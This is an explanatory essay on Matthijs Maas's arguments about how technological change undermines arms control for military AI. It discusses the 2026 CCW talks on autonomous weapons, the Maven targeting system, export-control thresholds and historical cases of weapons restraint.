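# Matthijs Maas on how technological change erodes arms control for military AI

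## Maas's work and the existing rules on military AI

Arms control is when states agree to limit weapons. An arms control regime is the set of treaties, norms and institutions they use to do this, and it can limit a weapon's development, possession or use. Negotiators write these limits with particular weapons in mind, usually ones their armed forces already have or fear. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas studies what happens to these agreements when the weapons change. He has mainly studied this for military AI, which means any military use of artificial intelligence.

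Maas gives a modest example of the problem in a footnote to his own book. During the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, so it had to set a minimum speed for what counted as one. According to Maas, in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, that threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991. By 2001, after six revisions, it was 85,000 million, more than four hundred times as high.

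Maas is a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and took his doctorate in law at the University of Copenhagen, according to his staff page, LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*. An older version of the page, LawAI's *Dr Matthijs Maas*, also lists him as an expert member of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023. Before that he worked at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and at the Dutch embassy in Beirut. Six of his works matter here:

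- *Innovation-Proof Global Governance for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) is about how new technology undoes arms control regimes, and how to build one that holds up.
- *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019) takes on international law as a whole, which AI may extend, replace in part or wear away.
- *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) draws lessons from nuclear weapons.
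- *Artificial Intelligence Governance Under Change* (2021) is his Copenhagen dissertation.
- *Paths Untaken* (2022) collects cases of technological restraint, in which states held back from a technology that looked promising.
- *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Oxford University Press, 2025) is his book on AI governance in general, civilian and military, and is free to read online.

The abstract on LawAI's page for the book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* describes three things that change at once: AI systems and their uses, international law (which AI alters), and the politics among the institutions that deal with AI. Maas adds that a regime need not be a single worldwide treaty to count as governance, or to work. This matters for military AI because no such treaty on it exists.

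### Arms control and the laws of war

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, govern how armed forces fight, whether with rifles or drones. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. Arms control deals with particular weapons, and much of it applies in peacetime. Its aims may have little to do with civilians, since two rivals may just want to save money or avoid a war brought on by fear of each other.

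Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions connects the two bodies of law. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check for itself whether international law would forbid the weapon's use. The US never joined the protocol, but it runs its own weapons reviews.

Arms control can ban a weapon or only limit its use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade states to use poison gas in war, but many of them went on making and storing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons, so inspectors can look for violations well before any weapon is used. A limit on use lets states keep the weapon and relies on commanders to hold back during a war. The submarine rules of the two world wars, discussed in a later section, were limits of this kind. Navies could keep their submarines but had to spare the people aboard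 merchant ships.

The treaty at the centre of the current debate, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), contains both kinds. It is a framework with 128 parties, and states add a protocol to it for each type of weapon. One protocol restricts the use of incendiary weapons. Another, adopted in 1995, bans blinding lasers, and diplomats often cite it as a ban adopted before anyone had used the weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and the one on lasers had 111 parties in May 2026.

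### Autonomous weapons and the wider category

Most of the public debate is about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. For example, a crew might send a drone over a stretch of front to hit any tank it finds. The crew choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular tank or the moment of attack. A gunner who fires a guided missile at a particular tank chooses both the tank and the moment, however advanced the missile's guidance.

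States did not agree on wording for this until 4 September 2026, when the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, the forum for the talks on LAWS, adopted a report by consensus. The report describes such a system as at least one weapon combined with other technology, all "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and attack a target, and to kill in doing so, without intervention from its operator. The description does not cover cases where the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). On that reading, the description covers the tank-hunting drone but not the gunner's missile.

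Aurel Sari thinks the formula settles less than it appears to (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A draft from the previous winter (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2025) used the phrase "functionally integrated" combination, which limited the description to parts that a weapon needs to work. Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under that wording the station was not part of the weapon. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program somewhere else may confirm it, and whichever launcher is free may fire. The parts that make up "the weapon" can differ from one attack to the next, and nobody can list them in advance. States might have to conduct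 Article 36 reviews of sensors and analysis software that are not weapons. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

The category of LAWS already had problems before anyone had based a rule on it, and it covers only part of military AI. Intelligence analysts use software to sift drone footage, planners use it to route supplies, and targeting staff use it to list proposed targets for an officer to approve. While a person picks the target and gives the order, none of this is a LAWS, so even a strict ban on LAWS would leave much of that software alone. But a list can determine who dies about as surely as a drone's sensor can, especially if the officer has a few seconds for each name and the software is usually right. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in November 2026 that armies were already deploying AI "in the targeting cycle", as The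 New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported.

Campaigners and many governments favour requiring meaningful human control, under which a person must keep real judgement over the use of force. This requirement could cover both cases. It applies to people rather than machines, so a new machine is not automatically exempt. But it is unclear what counts as "meaningful", such as whether the person must see the target or whether a button that calls off the attack is enough. In the UN talks the phrase has become "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes delegates still debating what that meant in September 2025.

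The September 2026 report states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and it calls on states to keep LAWS under a responsible human chain of command. It also calls for suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

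It is unclear how much of this is binding. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record, according to a UN transcript, that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page for the same session lists a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

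### The rules in December 2026

The binding law on military AI is the law that already applies to every weapon: the laws of war, Article 36 reviews for the states that accept them, and existing weapons treaties when an AI system carries something they ban. For example, arming a drone with sarin breaches the Chemical Weapons Convention whether a person or an AI system steers it.

Governments have also signed voluntary declarations, which announce a policy they can later drop without breaking any law. The main series comes from the summits on responsible military AI, which cover all military AI and not just LAWS. The US and China both endorsed the text from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The US signed the one from Seoul in 2024 but China did not, and neither signed the one from Spain in February 2026. The two leading AI powers have thus moved away from even non-binding declarations,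 which is a bad sign for binding agreements.

Everything else is still a proposal under discussion in Geneva. Parties to the CCW held informal meetings on LAWS from 2014 and set up the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "elements" of a possible instrument, which led to the September 2026 report. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's statement that 128 countries had agreed to it.

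On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations. The US, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The Assembly can decide by majority, but the CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

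The parties met for their seventh review conference on 16 November 2026 with incompatible plans for the expert group. 日本時事新聞 set them side by side:

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
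| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
| Decision of the conference | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

The decision came in the early hours of 21 November. It combined the date proposed by supporters of a protocol with the meeting days proposed by the US, and left open whether the result will be binding. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP, and the parties settled on "elaborate", as The New Indian Express reported. The expert group will now draft the instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus. Relations were so poor that the parties failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure.

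Opinions of the outcome vary with what people had hoped for. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A large majority of the parties wanted such rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The talks made a little progress, since drafting an instrument is more than listing its elements, but the hardest content is still missing. The ICRC had pointed out in a working paper that the experts mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law and could not agree on what to prohibit. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those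 whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second proposal had wide support but dropped out of the final text.

A protocol would also be weaker without the main military powers. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. If Japan joined a protocol and they did not, 日本時事新聞 points out, Japan would take on obligations that didn't cover its neighbours' weapons. In 2024 the Japanese government had argued for "effective rules" over legally binding provisions, and for including every state with advanced technology.

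Governments on both sides in Geneva cited the pace of technology to support their positions. The US argued in its working paper that a non-binding document is easier to revise as the technology and military practice change, and that states can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS, and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Brazil was one of the seven countries that wanted a protocol put forward within a year. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, saw the pace of technology as a reason to hurry, telling the Associated Press in a report carried by ABC News that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

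## The argument that military AI will erode the rules

In two 2019 articles, Maas argued that a new military technology can undermine a rule if it doesn't match anything the rule describes, or if it changes what states gain and lose by keeping the rule. This pessimistic argument depends less on speed, which was the delegates' main focus when they talked about technology in Geneva.

In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019), Maas argues that new technology may bypass rules focused on keeping meaningful human control over LAWS.

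### Direct and indirect disruption

Direct disruption happens when a new capability doesn't fit the categories of existing rules. Liu, Maas and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, give the example of AI that analyses data to track a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. They think this differs enough from anything in existing treaties that it might need its own treaty. They think fully autonomous weapons would be easier to deal with, since states could plausibly cover them in a protocol to the CCW.

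The tracking example is less clear-cut than it looks, because even before AI, no arms control treaty limited how well a navy could track another navy's submarines. That gap mattered less while submarines were very hard to find.

So this is also an example of indirect disruption, through changed risks. A country whose submarines can survive a surprise attack can afford to wait before it retaliates. If it suspects that a rival can find them all, it has a reason to fire early in a crisis. Both countries could respect every limit on their number of missiles and still be in more danger than before. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke outline six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make nuclear escalation more likely.

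New technology can also change incentives. Liu and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal to connect AI to the US nuclear force, because faster attacks leave a president less time to respond. A government that would never have considered this with an hour's warning might consider it with five minutes. But Liu and colleagues cite the proposal as something that states could do and had not done because of serious outstanding concerns, so the stronger incentive had not been enough.

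Changed values are harder to identify, but the same article has a case that seems to fit. The laws of war exist partly to reduce unnecessary suffering, and advocates of autonomous weapons say these weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. If people come to believe this, legal objections to the weapons will weaken, and using them may even start to look like a duty. People would still care about sparing civilians, but they would see that as a reason to allow the weapons rather than oppose them. The US made a mild version of this argument in Geneva.

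Much of this scheme is older than Maas's articles. He relies on Picker's *A View from 40,000 Feet* (2001) for the history of how technology has shaped international law. In the same year, David Friedman argued that technology affects law by changing how easy it is to break or enforce a rule, the facts that justify it, or the facts assumed in it. This resembles the distinction between direct and indirect disruption. Maas's contribution is to apply these ideas to AI and to treaties, which no legislature can update over a state's objection.

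### Development, displacement and destruction

In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), Maas describes three possible outcomes for the law afterwards, and a single technology can produce all of them at once. Liu and colleagues use the example of drones, which create a need for new rules on liability and no-fly zones, help the police watch people, and help gangs smuggle drugs past the usual checks.

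Legal development means that lawmakers or courts patch the law, or extend it to cover the new technology. Maas takes his list of the problems that call for this from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses:

- There may be no rule at all, as with AI that tracks submarines.
- It may be uncertain which rule applies. A machine that picks its own targets is partly like a weapon and partly like the person who uses one.
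- A rule may cover too much or too little. Some scholars think a loophole in US company law already lets an AI system control a company.
- A rule may be obsolete. If machines replaced most soldiers, the rules on prisoners of war would have little left to apply to. A rule can also become too expensive to enforce, for instance if fake videos make it hard to trust the evidence in a human rights investigation.

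Legal displacement means that technology takes over some of the law's functions. Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, describes three ways this could happen. States could automate the writing of rules and the settling of disputes, automate monitoring and enforcement, or replace some rules with technology that controls behaviour directly, an idea Roger Brownsword had developed for law in general. For example, a drone's software could prevent it from flying over a hospital, whereas today the pilot must follow a rule against attacking the hospital.

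Maas expected AI to help check compliance, but in 2019 he thought the prospects for an automated international law were slim, and he was still doubtful in 2025. He would automate only the parts of international law that nobody contests, and only where opponents can't easily fool the system with poisoned data. He also excludes cases where transparency conflicts with security, such as when an inspection tool that collects enough information to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets.

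Legal destruction is the erosion of a body of law, which can happen without anyone renouncing a treaty. Liu and colleagues describe a "default" outcome in which a real problem appears but neglect, lobbying or deadlock keeps the law from changing. The mismatch then grows with each new use of the technology, and people stop expecting the law to deal with it. The rules on submarine warfare, covered in a later section, are the usual historical example.

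Maas thinks legal development could in principle handle many of the challenges from AI. He still expects AI to be destructive in key areas of international law, because gaps in the law will be hard to patch in practice and because AI's strategic value gives powerful states less reason to take part in legal regimes or comply with them.

These reasons reinforce each other. Closing a gap in a treaty requires the consent of the states it would bind. The states whose consent matters most are usually the ones that lead in the technology, and they gain the most from leaving the gap open. So states may well leave gaps open for capabilities that win wars, while closing them for capabilities that nobody values much.

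Timing makes this worse. Liu and colleagues cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1981. Early on, nobody can predict what a technology will do to society, and by the time the harm is obvious, the technology is often too embedded to control easily. An army that has reorganised its staff around a piece of software will defend it harder than it would have defended a prototype.

Maas sees "some risk of obsolescence" for particular regimes, which is a more modest conclusion than the word "destruction" suggests. He does not predict the end of international law.

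### A targeting system with a person in charge

Maven is a good test of the argument because it is in use and a person approves each target. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017, according to Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), and first worked on software that finds objects in drone footage. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which puts data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map, flags possible targets and helps staff match each one to a weapon. NATO bought a version in 2025. Several countries now use AI decision-support systems in military operations, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*.

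If states adopted a treaty on LAWS using the description from September 2026, Maven would fall outside it, because an officer decides on the specific target and the timing. Even if Maven's sensors and software counted as part of a weapon under the loose wording that worries Aurel Sari, that weapon would still not be a LAWS.

This is direct disruption, but only of the treaty on LAWS. The laws of war still apply to the officer's decision, but no treaty specifies how long the officer must look, what evidence the screen must show, or how many targets one person may approve in an hour.

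Software also changes the risks, because one flaw can put the same kind of mistake on every list it produces, whereas a tired analyst may misjudge one building. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, argues that many military AI applications will remain prone to "normal accidents", which are failures that complex systems produce even when everyone does their job. He concludes that assurances of meaningful human control are "largely inadequate". If he is right, extending the LAWS treaty to Maven wouldn't help much, because a person already approves each target.

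A made-up example shows how faster targeting changes an army's incentives. Suppose an officer who spends ten minutes on each target can approve 6 an hour, while an officer with good software spends 30 seconds and can approve 120. A treaty requiring ten minutes per target would cut the faster army's approvals by 95% but wouldn't slow an army without the software. The faster army would also have no easy way to check whether a rival with similar software was really taking the ten minutes.

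Values could shift too, if a generation of officers learned to spend 30 seconds on each target and came to regard that as a normal level of care. Nobody can show this yet, and it is the most speculative part of the example.

All three outcomes are possible for Maven. States could develop the law by setting a minimum standard for approvals, which would go further than the September report's call to guard against automation bias. Displacement might mean software that records the time and evidence behind each approval and refuses to list protected sites. This could work well inside one army, but no army would want to show those records to a rival, since they would reveal its sources and tactics. Under destruction, the law would still require officers to check each target, but they would meet that duty by clicking a button.

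The Maven example supports Maas's argument by showing how easily a system can bypass a rule about LAWS. But it doesn't show that AI has eroded an existing arms control regime, because states have not adopted a treaty on LAWS.

### Does the law not fit, or do states not want it?

Maas's two reasons call for different remedies. Better drafting may help if the law doesn't fit, but it won't help if powerful states don't want the law, and may even make them more reluctant.

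Several scholars doubt that the law fits AI so badly. Ebrahim Afsah examines AI's effects on national security, including autonomous weapons, and concludes that existing legal frameworks can cover most of the risks. Liu and colleagues themselves cite Martina Kunz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for a similar view. In an interview with ICDS (2025), Ryan Calo, who has written on robot law for years, rejects the idea that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate effectively.

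Lawyers have also raised false alarms before. Liu and colleagues cite Picker's examples, which include a 1960s proposal for a "Center of the Earth Treaty" and plans in the 1970s to regulate weather control. New technology also doesn't always need a new rule. Bennett Moses pointed out that traffic rules apply to cars with electric windows, and nobody writes articles asking for clarification.

On the other side, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing frameworks fail to separate weapons that use modern AI, which brings its own risks, from older autonomous weapons. It proposes a new definition based on how the weapon behaves. The poor fit between the frameworks and modern AI is a real problem, but a drafting committee could work on it.

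The talks in Geneva are some evidence that getting governments to accept binding rules is harder than describing LAWS. Even after the experts had settled on a description, though an imperfect one, governments could not agree that the result should be binding.

There is plenty of other evidence that the leading states don't want binding rules. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the US and China are investing so much in it. Maas would agree, though he worries about its effect on the law. Chatham House describes a deadlock over AI agreements in general. The US has no incentive to limit its own AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training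 methods.

It is less clear that AI caused this reluctance. Maas claims that new capabilities wear down the reasons states used to have for arms control. The US and China's retreat from the summit declarations fits this claim, but the US also changed president before it stopped signing them. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". That sounds like a view about legal limits on war in general, which a government could hold without AI.

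Verification involves both the technology and states' willingness to accept rules. A state may want a rule if its rivals will obey it, but refuse because it can't check whether they do. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out, in a discussion of artificial general intelligence, that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that others can see. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell from a satellite photograph what software a command post runs. Here a feature of the technology does explain why states are unwilling, and it is probably the best support for Maas's expectation.

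The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that changed incentives will mostly turn states against rules, because danger can also make rivals want them. Kritski and Almeida (2026) report in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that US and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, and they describe the two countries as facing shared risks without shared rules. If AI makes submarines easier to find, both navies might gain from a limit on tracking them. Whether they would agree to one depends on how each weighs the danger against the advantage, which can't be predicted from Maas's categories.

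### What the 2025 book changes

*Architectures of Global AI Governance* applies the same three outcomes to governance as a whole, including institutions and informal norms as well as law. In *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Rayón-Viña (2026) considers destruction perhaps the most important of the three. She reports that the book attributes it partly to law that can't adapt, either because political interests block the change or because the concepts don't work. Her example of the conceptual problem is cyberweapons, which have no clear physical signature for a rule to refer to.

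The book also discusses AI as a weapon against law at greater length. States or others could use it to manipulate public opinion, undermine trust in elections or exploit the weaknesses of international institutions. These uses are more hostile than anything in the Maven example, where the damage to the law is a side effect. Maas had already listed "asymmetric weapon" and "driver of value shifts" among ten roles for AI in his 2021 paper.

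The book is less fatalistic than the 2019 articles. According to its abstract on LawAI's site, AI's path "is not preordained" and governing it is a human choice. This shift began in the dissertation. Introducing it in a post titled *'Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change' (PhD dissertation)*, Maas wrote that AI could help states support treaties as well as contest them, and so change how much cooperation is possible. He thought most of the analysis had held up, though he would refine some conclusions. The book also recommends regulating the changes a technology causes in society rather than the device itself, which leads to his proposals for adaptable rules in the next section.

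Rayón-Viña finds Maas's diagnosis very clear, but her main complaint is that he only touches on the politics of who gains and who loses from each reform. She particularly wants to know why anyone who benefits from secrecy or rapid change would agree to restrain themselves.

Maas's writing contains part of an answer. Powerful states and their interests are central to *International Law Does Not Compute*, and the 2021 paper calls AI a "differential enabler", which suggests AI helps some actors more than others. In his mock interview about the book, Maas asked himself why anyone should still bother with international governance. He replied that the conditions for governing technology have often shifted suddenly and could do so again. He also admits that the book leaves many questions open.

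This is a reason not to give up, but it leaves open what a negotiator should offer. Rayón-Viña herself says that the book's method for analysing a regime starts with the regime's origins and political viability, so her question clearly belongs there. For Maven, someone would have to work out what an army that approves 120 targets an hour would accept in return for going back to 6.

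## The argument that rules can adapt and states can hold back

*Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?*, the 2019 article in which Maas describes direct and indirect disruption, also looks for ways to withstand both. He defines innovation-proof governance as rules and institutions that hold up or adapt as the technology changes. The article discusses two objections to this idea and compares the strengths and weaknesses of three approaches. It offers considerations for keeping military AI "lawful, ethical, stabilizing, and safe" rather than a definitive blueprint. Maas wrote about how to design such governance at much greater length in his 2025 book.

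### What a rule should cover

The book divides AI into four layers, which Rayón-Viña lists as techniques, capabilities, applications and effects on society. For a drone that hunts tanks, the technique might be a neural network trained on images, the capability is recognising a vehicle without help, and the application is the drone itself. One effect might be that commanders attack more often because they no longer risk a pilot. Negotiators could write a rule for any of these layers, and some would last longer than others.

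In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's book, Chesterman (2026) describes Maas as sceptical of bans on techniques. The kind of network such a ban would cover also sorts holiday photos, and in a few years engineers may replace it with something the ban doesn't mention. Red lines have worked better in the past, but someone has to specify the harm they are meant to prevent. A red line keeping AI out of nuclear command and control seems to be gaining support. Maas himself proposes focusing on capabilities, and he considers how amenable different military applications are to regulation.

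A rule about a capability can outlast many devices. For example, "no machine may choose a human target by itself" would apply to a drone, a robot boat or something nobody has built yet. But Rayón-Viña points out that general rules can become too broad to work well, while precise ones go out of date. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" could still apply after almost any invention, because it requires so little. A rule that an officer must spend ten minutes on each target is easy to apply at first, but becomes hard to apply if the software lists forty buildings as one target.

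Negotiators can combine a general ban in the treaty with details in a list that is easier to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, and separate lists name the chemicals that need special controls. In 2019, the year after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the convention's members added the Novichok agents to the strictest list. The general ban made it illegal to use Novichok as a weapon even before it was listed.

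### The supercomputer threshold

US export controls on supercomputers relied only on a numerical speed threshold, which the government kept raising. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above the threshold to countries such as China and Russia. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows some of the steps, using figures from Maas and from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

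| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1991 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 1 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The threshold rose 436-fold between 1991 and 2001, doubling on average about every 14 months. Some increase was unavoidable, since by 2001 the original threshold would have covered ordinary office computers. But the last two increases raised the threshold almost sevenfold in the 17 months to January 2002, while the average pace would have raised it about 2.4-fold.

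Whether this was adaptation or retreat depends on how officials chose the new thresholds. It would be adaptation if they had identified the military tasks that a computer of a given speed made possible, then moved the threshold to restrict computers capable of the worrying ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the president's report on the January 2001 changes had not covered all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new thresholds, or assessed their implications for national security.

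GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) came to a similar conclusion about the next increase. The government had expected computers with 32 Itanium processors to become widely available, but only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had one, as IT World Canada reported. GAO called the decision "analytically weak" and said it relied on inadequate information from the computer industry. So the government had raised the threshold ahead of both the market and the military analysis, partly on information from companies that wanted to sell the machines.

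The government's one good argument was that buyers could link many cheaper computers into a cluster, which a limit on the speed of each machine can't do much to prevent. In 2006 the president told Congress that he was also replacing the formula for measuring performance, GAO reported. This looks more like a retreat than an adaptation, although some of it was probably sensible. The rule stayed in force for years, but that is weak evidence that it kept useful computers from the countries it was aimed at.

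Regulators have since returned to thresholds of this kind for AI. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total calculation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) questions whether this number separates risky models from safe ones and whether it will stay useful. It adds that developers might avoid such thresholds by splitting training across reporting boundaries, which is similar to the old trick of clustering computers, or by using distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

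A treaty on military AI could borrow the idea of a revisable number, but it would need an agreed purpose for judging each revision and evidence from someone other than the armies and companies it regulates.

### Three lessons from nuclear weapons

In a second 2019 article, Maas drew three lessons from nuclear arms control, two of them encouraging. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon when states build them into institutions. A government that has joined a treaty and admitted inspectors can still change its mind, but it must break a public promise and overrule the officials responsible for keeping it.

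Military AI has few institutions of this kind. Chesterman notes that human rights norms grew partly because states deliberately began with commitments that many would join, even if the obligations were shallow. The summit declarations on military AI could have been a similar start, but the US and China have stopped signing them.

The second lesson is that organised communities of experts can get arms control started, as they did for autonomous weapons. According to Chesterman, the first efforts at global regulation began around 2009, when specialists founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Campaign groups took up the issue, a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013, and the issue reached the CCW the next year. But twelve years of talks there have produced no binding rule, so experts seem better at getting a subject onto the agenda than at securing binding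 rules.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI researchers should work with diplomats and military leaders. They worry that arms makers are forming partnerships with AI companies while researchers often concentrate on superintelligent AI. AI researchers could help officials with difficult technical questions, such as what an inspector could learn from a model. Rayón-Viña complains that Maas doesn't explore who would pay for such work or oversee it. Funding and oversight matter more if the people who understand the systems best work for the companies that sell them.

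The third lesson is that "normal accidents" undermine assurances of meaningful human control. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems have so many interacting parts, and so little slack between them, that small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Extra safeguards help, but they also add parts whose faults can combine with others.

A strike in 2026 shows what can go wrong even with people in the process. On 28 February, the first day of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, including more than 110 children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation into the likely cause. The investigation found that the Maven Smart System had used old data classifying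 the site as a military compound, although the school had been there for over a decade.

In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps and a targeting mistake by its own intelligence officers. AI didn't create this kind of error, but software can pass it on faster, to staff who have less time to question each target.

This is a problem for rules that require human control, because they assume that the person in charge can notice a mistake and has time to act. An officer who sees a plausible label on a screen may have no reason to doubt it and no way to check it. The army can then comply with the rule and still hit the school. The rule would still help establish who was responsible, but it wouldn't do much to prevent accidents.

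Limits on what the system may do depend less on the officer's attention. If an autonomous weapon may only operate for an hour in a small area without civilians, a mistake can do less harm. The September 2026 report also calls for such limits. Maas's argument implies that they deserve at least as much attention as the wording about control.

### Weapons that states gave up

Maas made a broader case for optimism in an essay on technological restraint, Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Restraint here means a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. The essay is mainly about whether anyone could hold back advanced AI, but many of its examples are weapons:

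- The US, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust", which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They did this even though an attempt at a treaty ban had failed.
- The US did not pursue cruise missiles powered by nuclear ramjets, or several space-based missile defences. Maas attributes this to worries about risk and to treaty commitments.
- Projects for nuclear-powered aircraft ended because of risk and cost.
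- India's nuclear weapons programme ran late because of political and bureaucratic infighting. This was a delay, since India did eventually build the bomb.

According to the essay, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so if each had one programme, 22 to 29 programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. This supports the lesson that proliferation can be slowed, although the total includes programmes that governments only considered, which are much easier to abandon than those close to producing a bomb.

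Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed. Weapons that were never built are usually forgotten. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Even when people remember such a project, they may assume that the state would have raced to build the weapon if it could have worked.

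But counting every rejected idea as restraint would make states look more cautious than they are, because armed forces often reject ideas that are expensive or that something else does better. The best evidence of restraint comes from cases in which a government thought a weapon would work, wanted what it offered and still rejected it. Maas accepts that the reasons are hard to separate, and says that risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure seem to have been decisive in only a few cases.

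Maas writes that treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. But the US stopped seeding clouds over Southeast Asia in 1972, and states did not sign the convention against hostile weather modification until 1977. The treaty may have stopped anyone from starting again, but it can't have ended the original operation.

A civilian example drew a similar objection. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the US partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine. A reader commenting on a repost of the essay found this very implausible and thought weak batteries a likelier cause. Another reply suggested that the two causes were connected, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand crank. If the reader is right about the batteries, buyers chose the better machine, and the case is little evidence about restraint.

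Maas presented this work as early. In an online comment, he said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. He also thought AI lacked several features that had made other technologies easier to restrain. Some abandoned technologies needed years of investment before they produced anything useful, whereas AI companies can sell products along the way. Some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, but AI has many developers, so an army that one company turns away can try another.

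Chesterman mentions a dispute of this kind between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the military not to use the company's model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A supplier's refusal can slow an army down, but it doesn't bind anyone other than that supplier.

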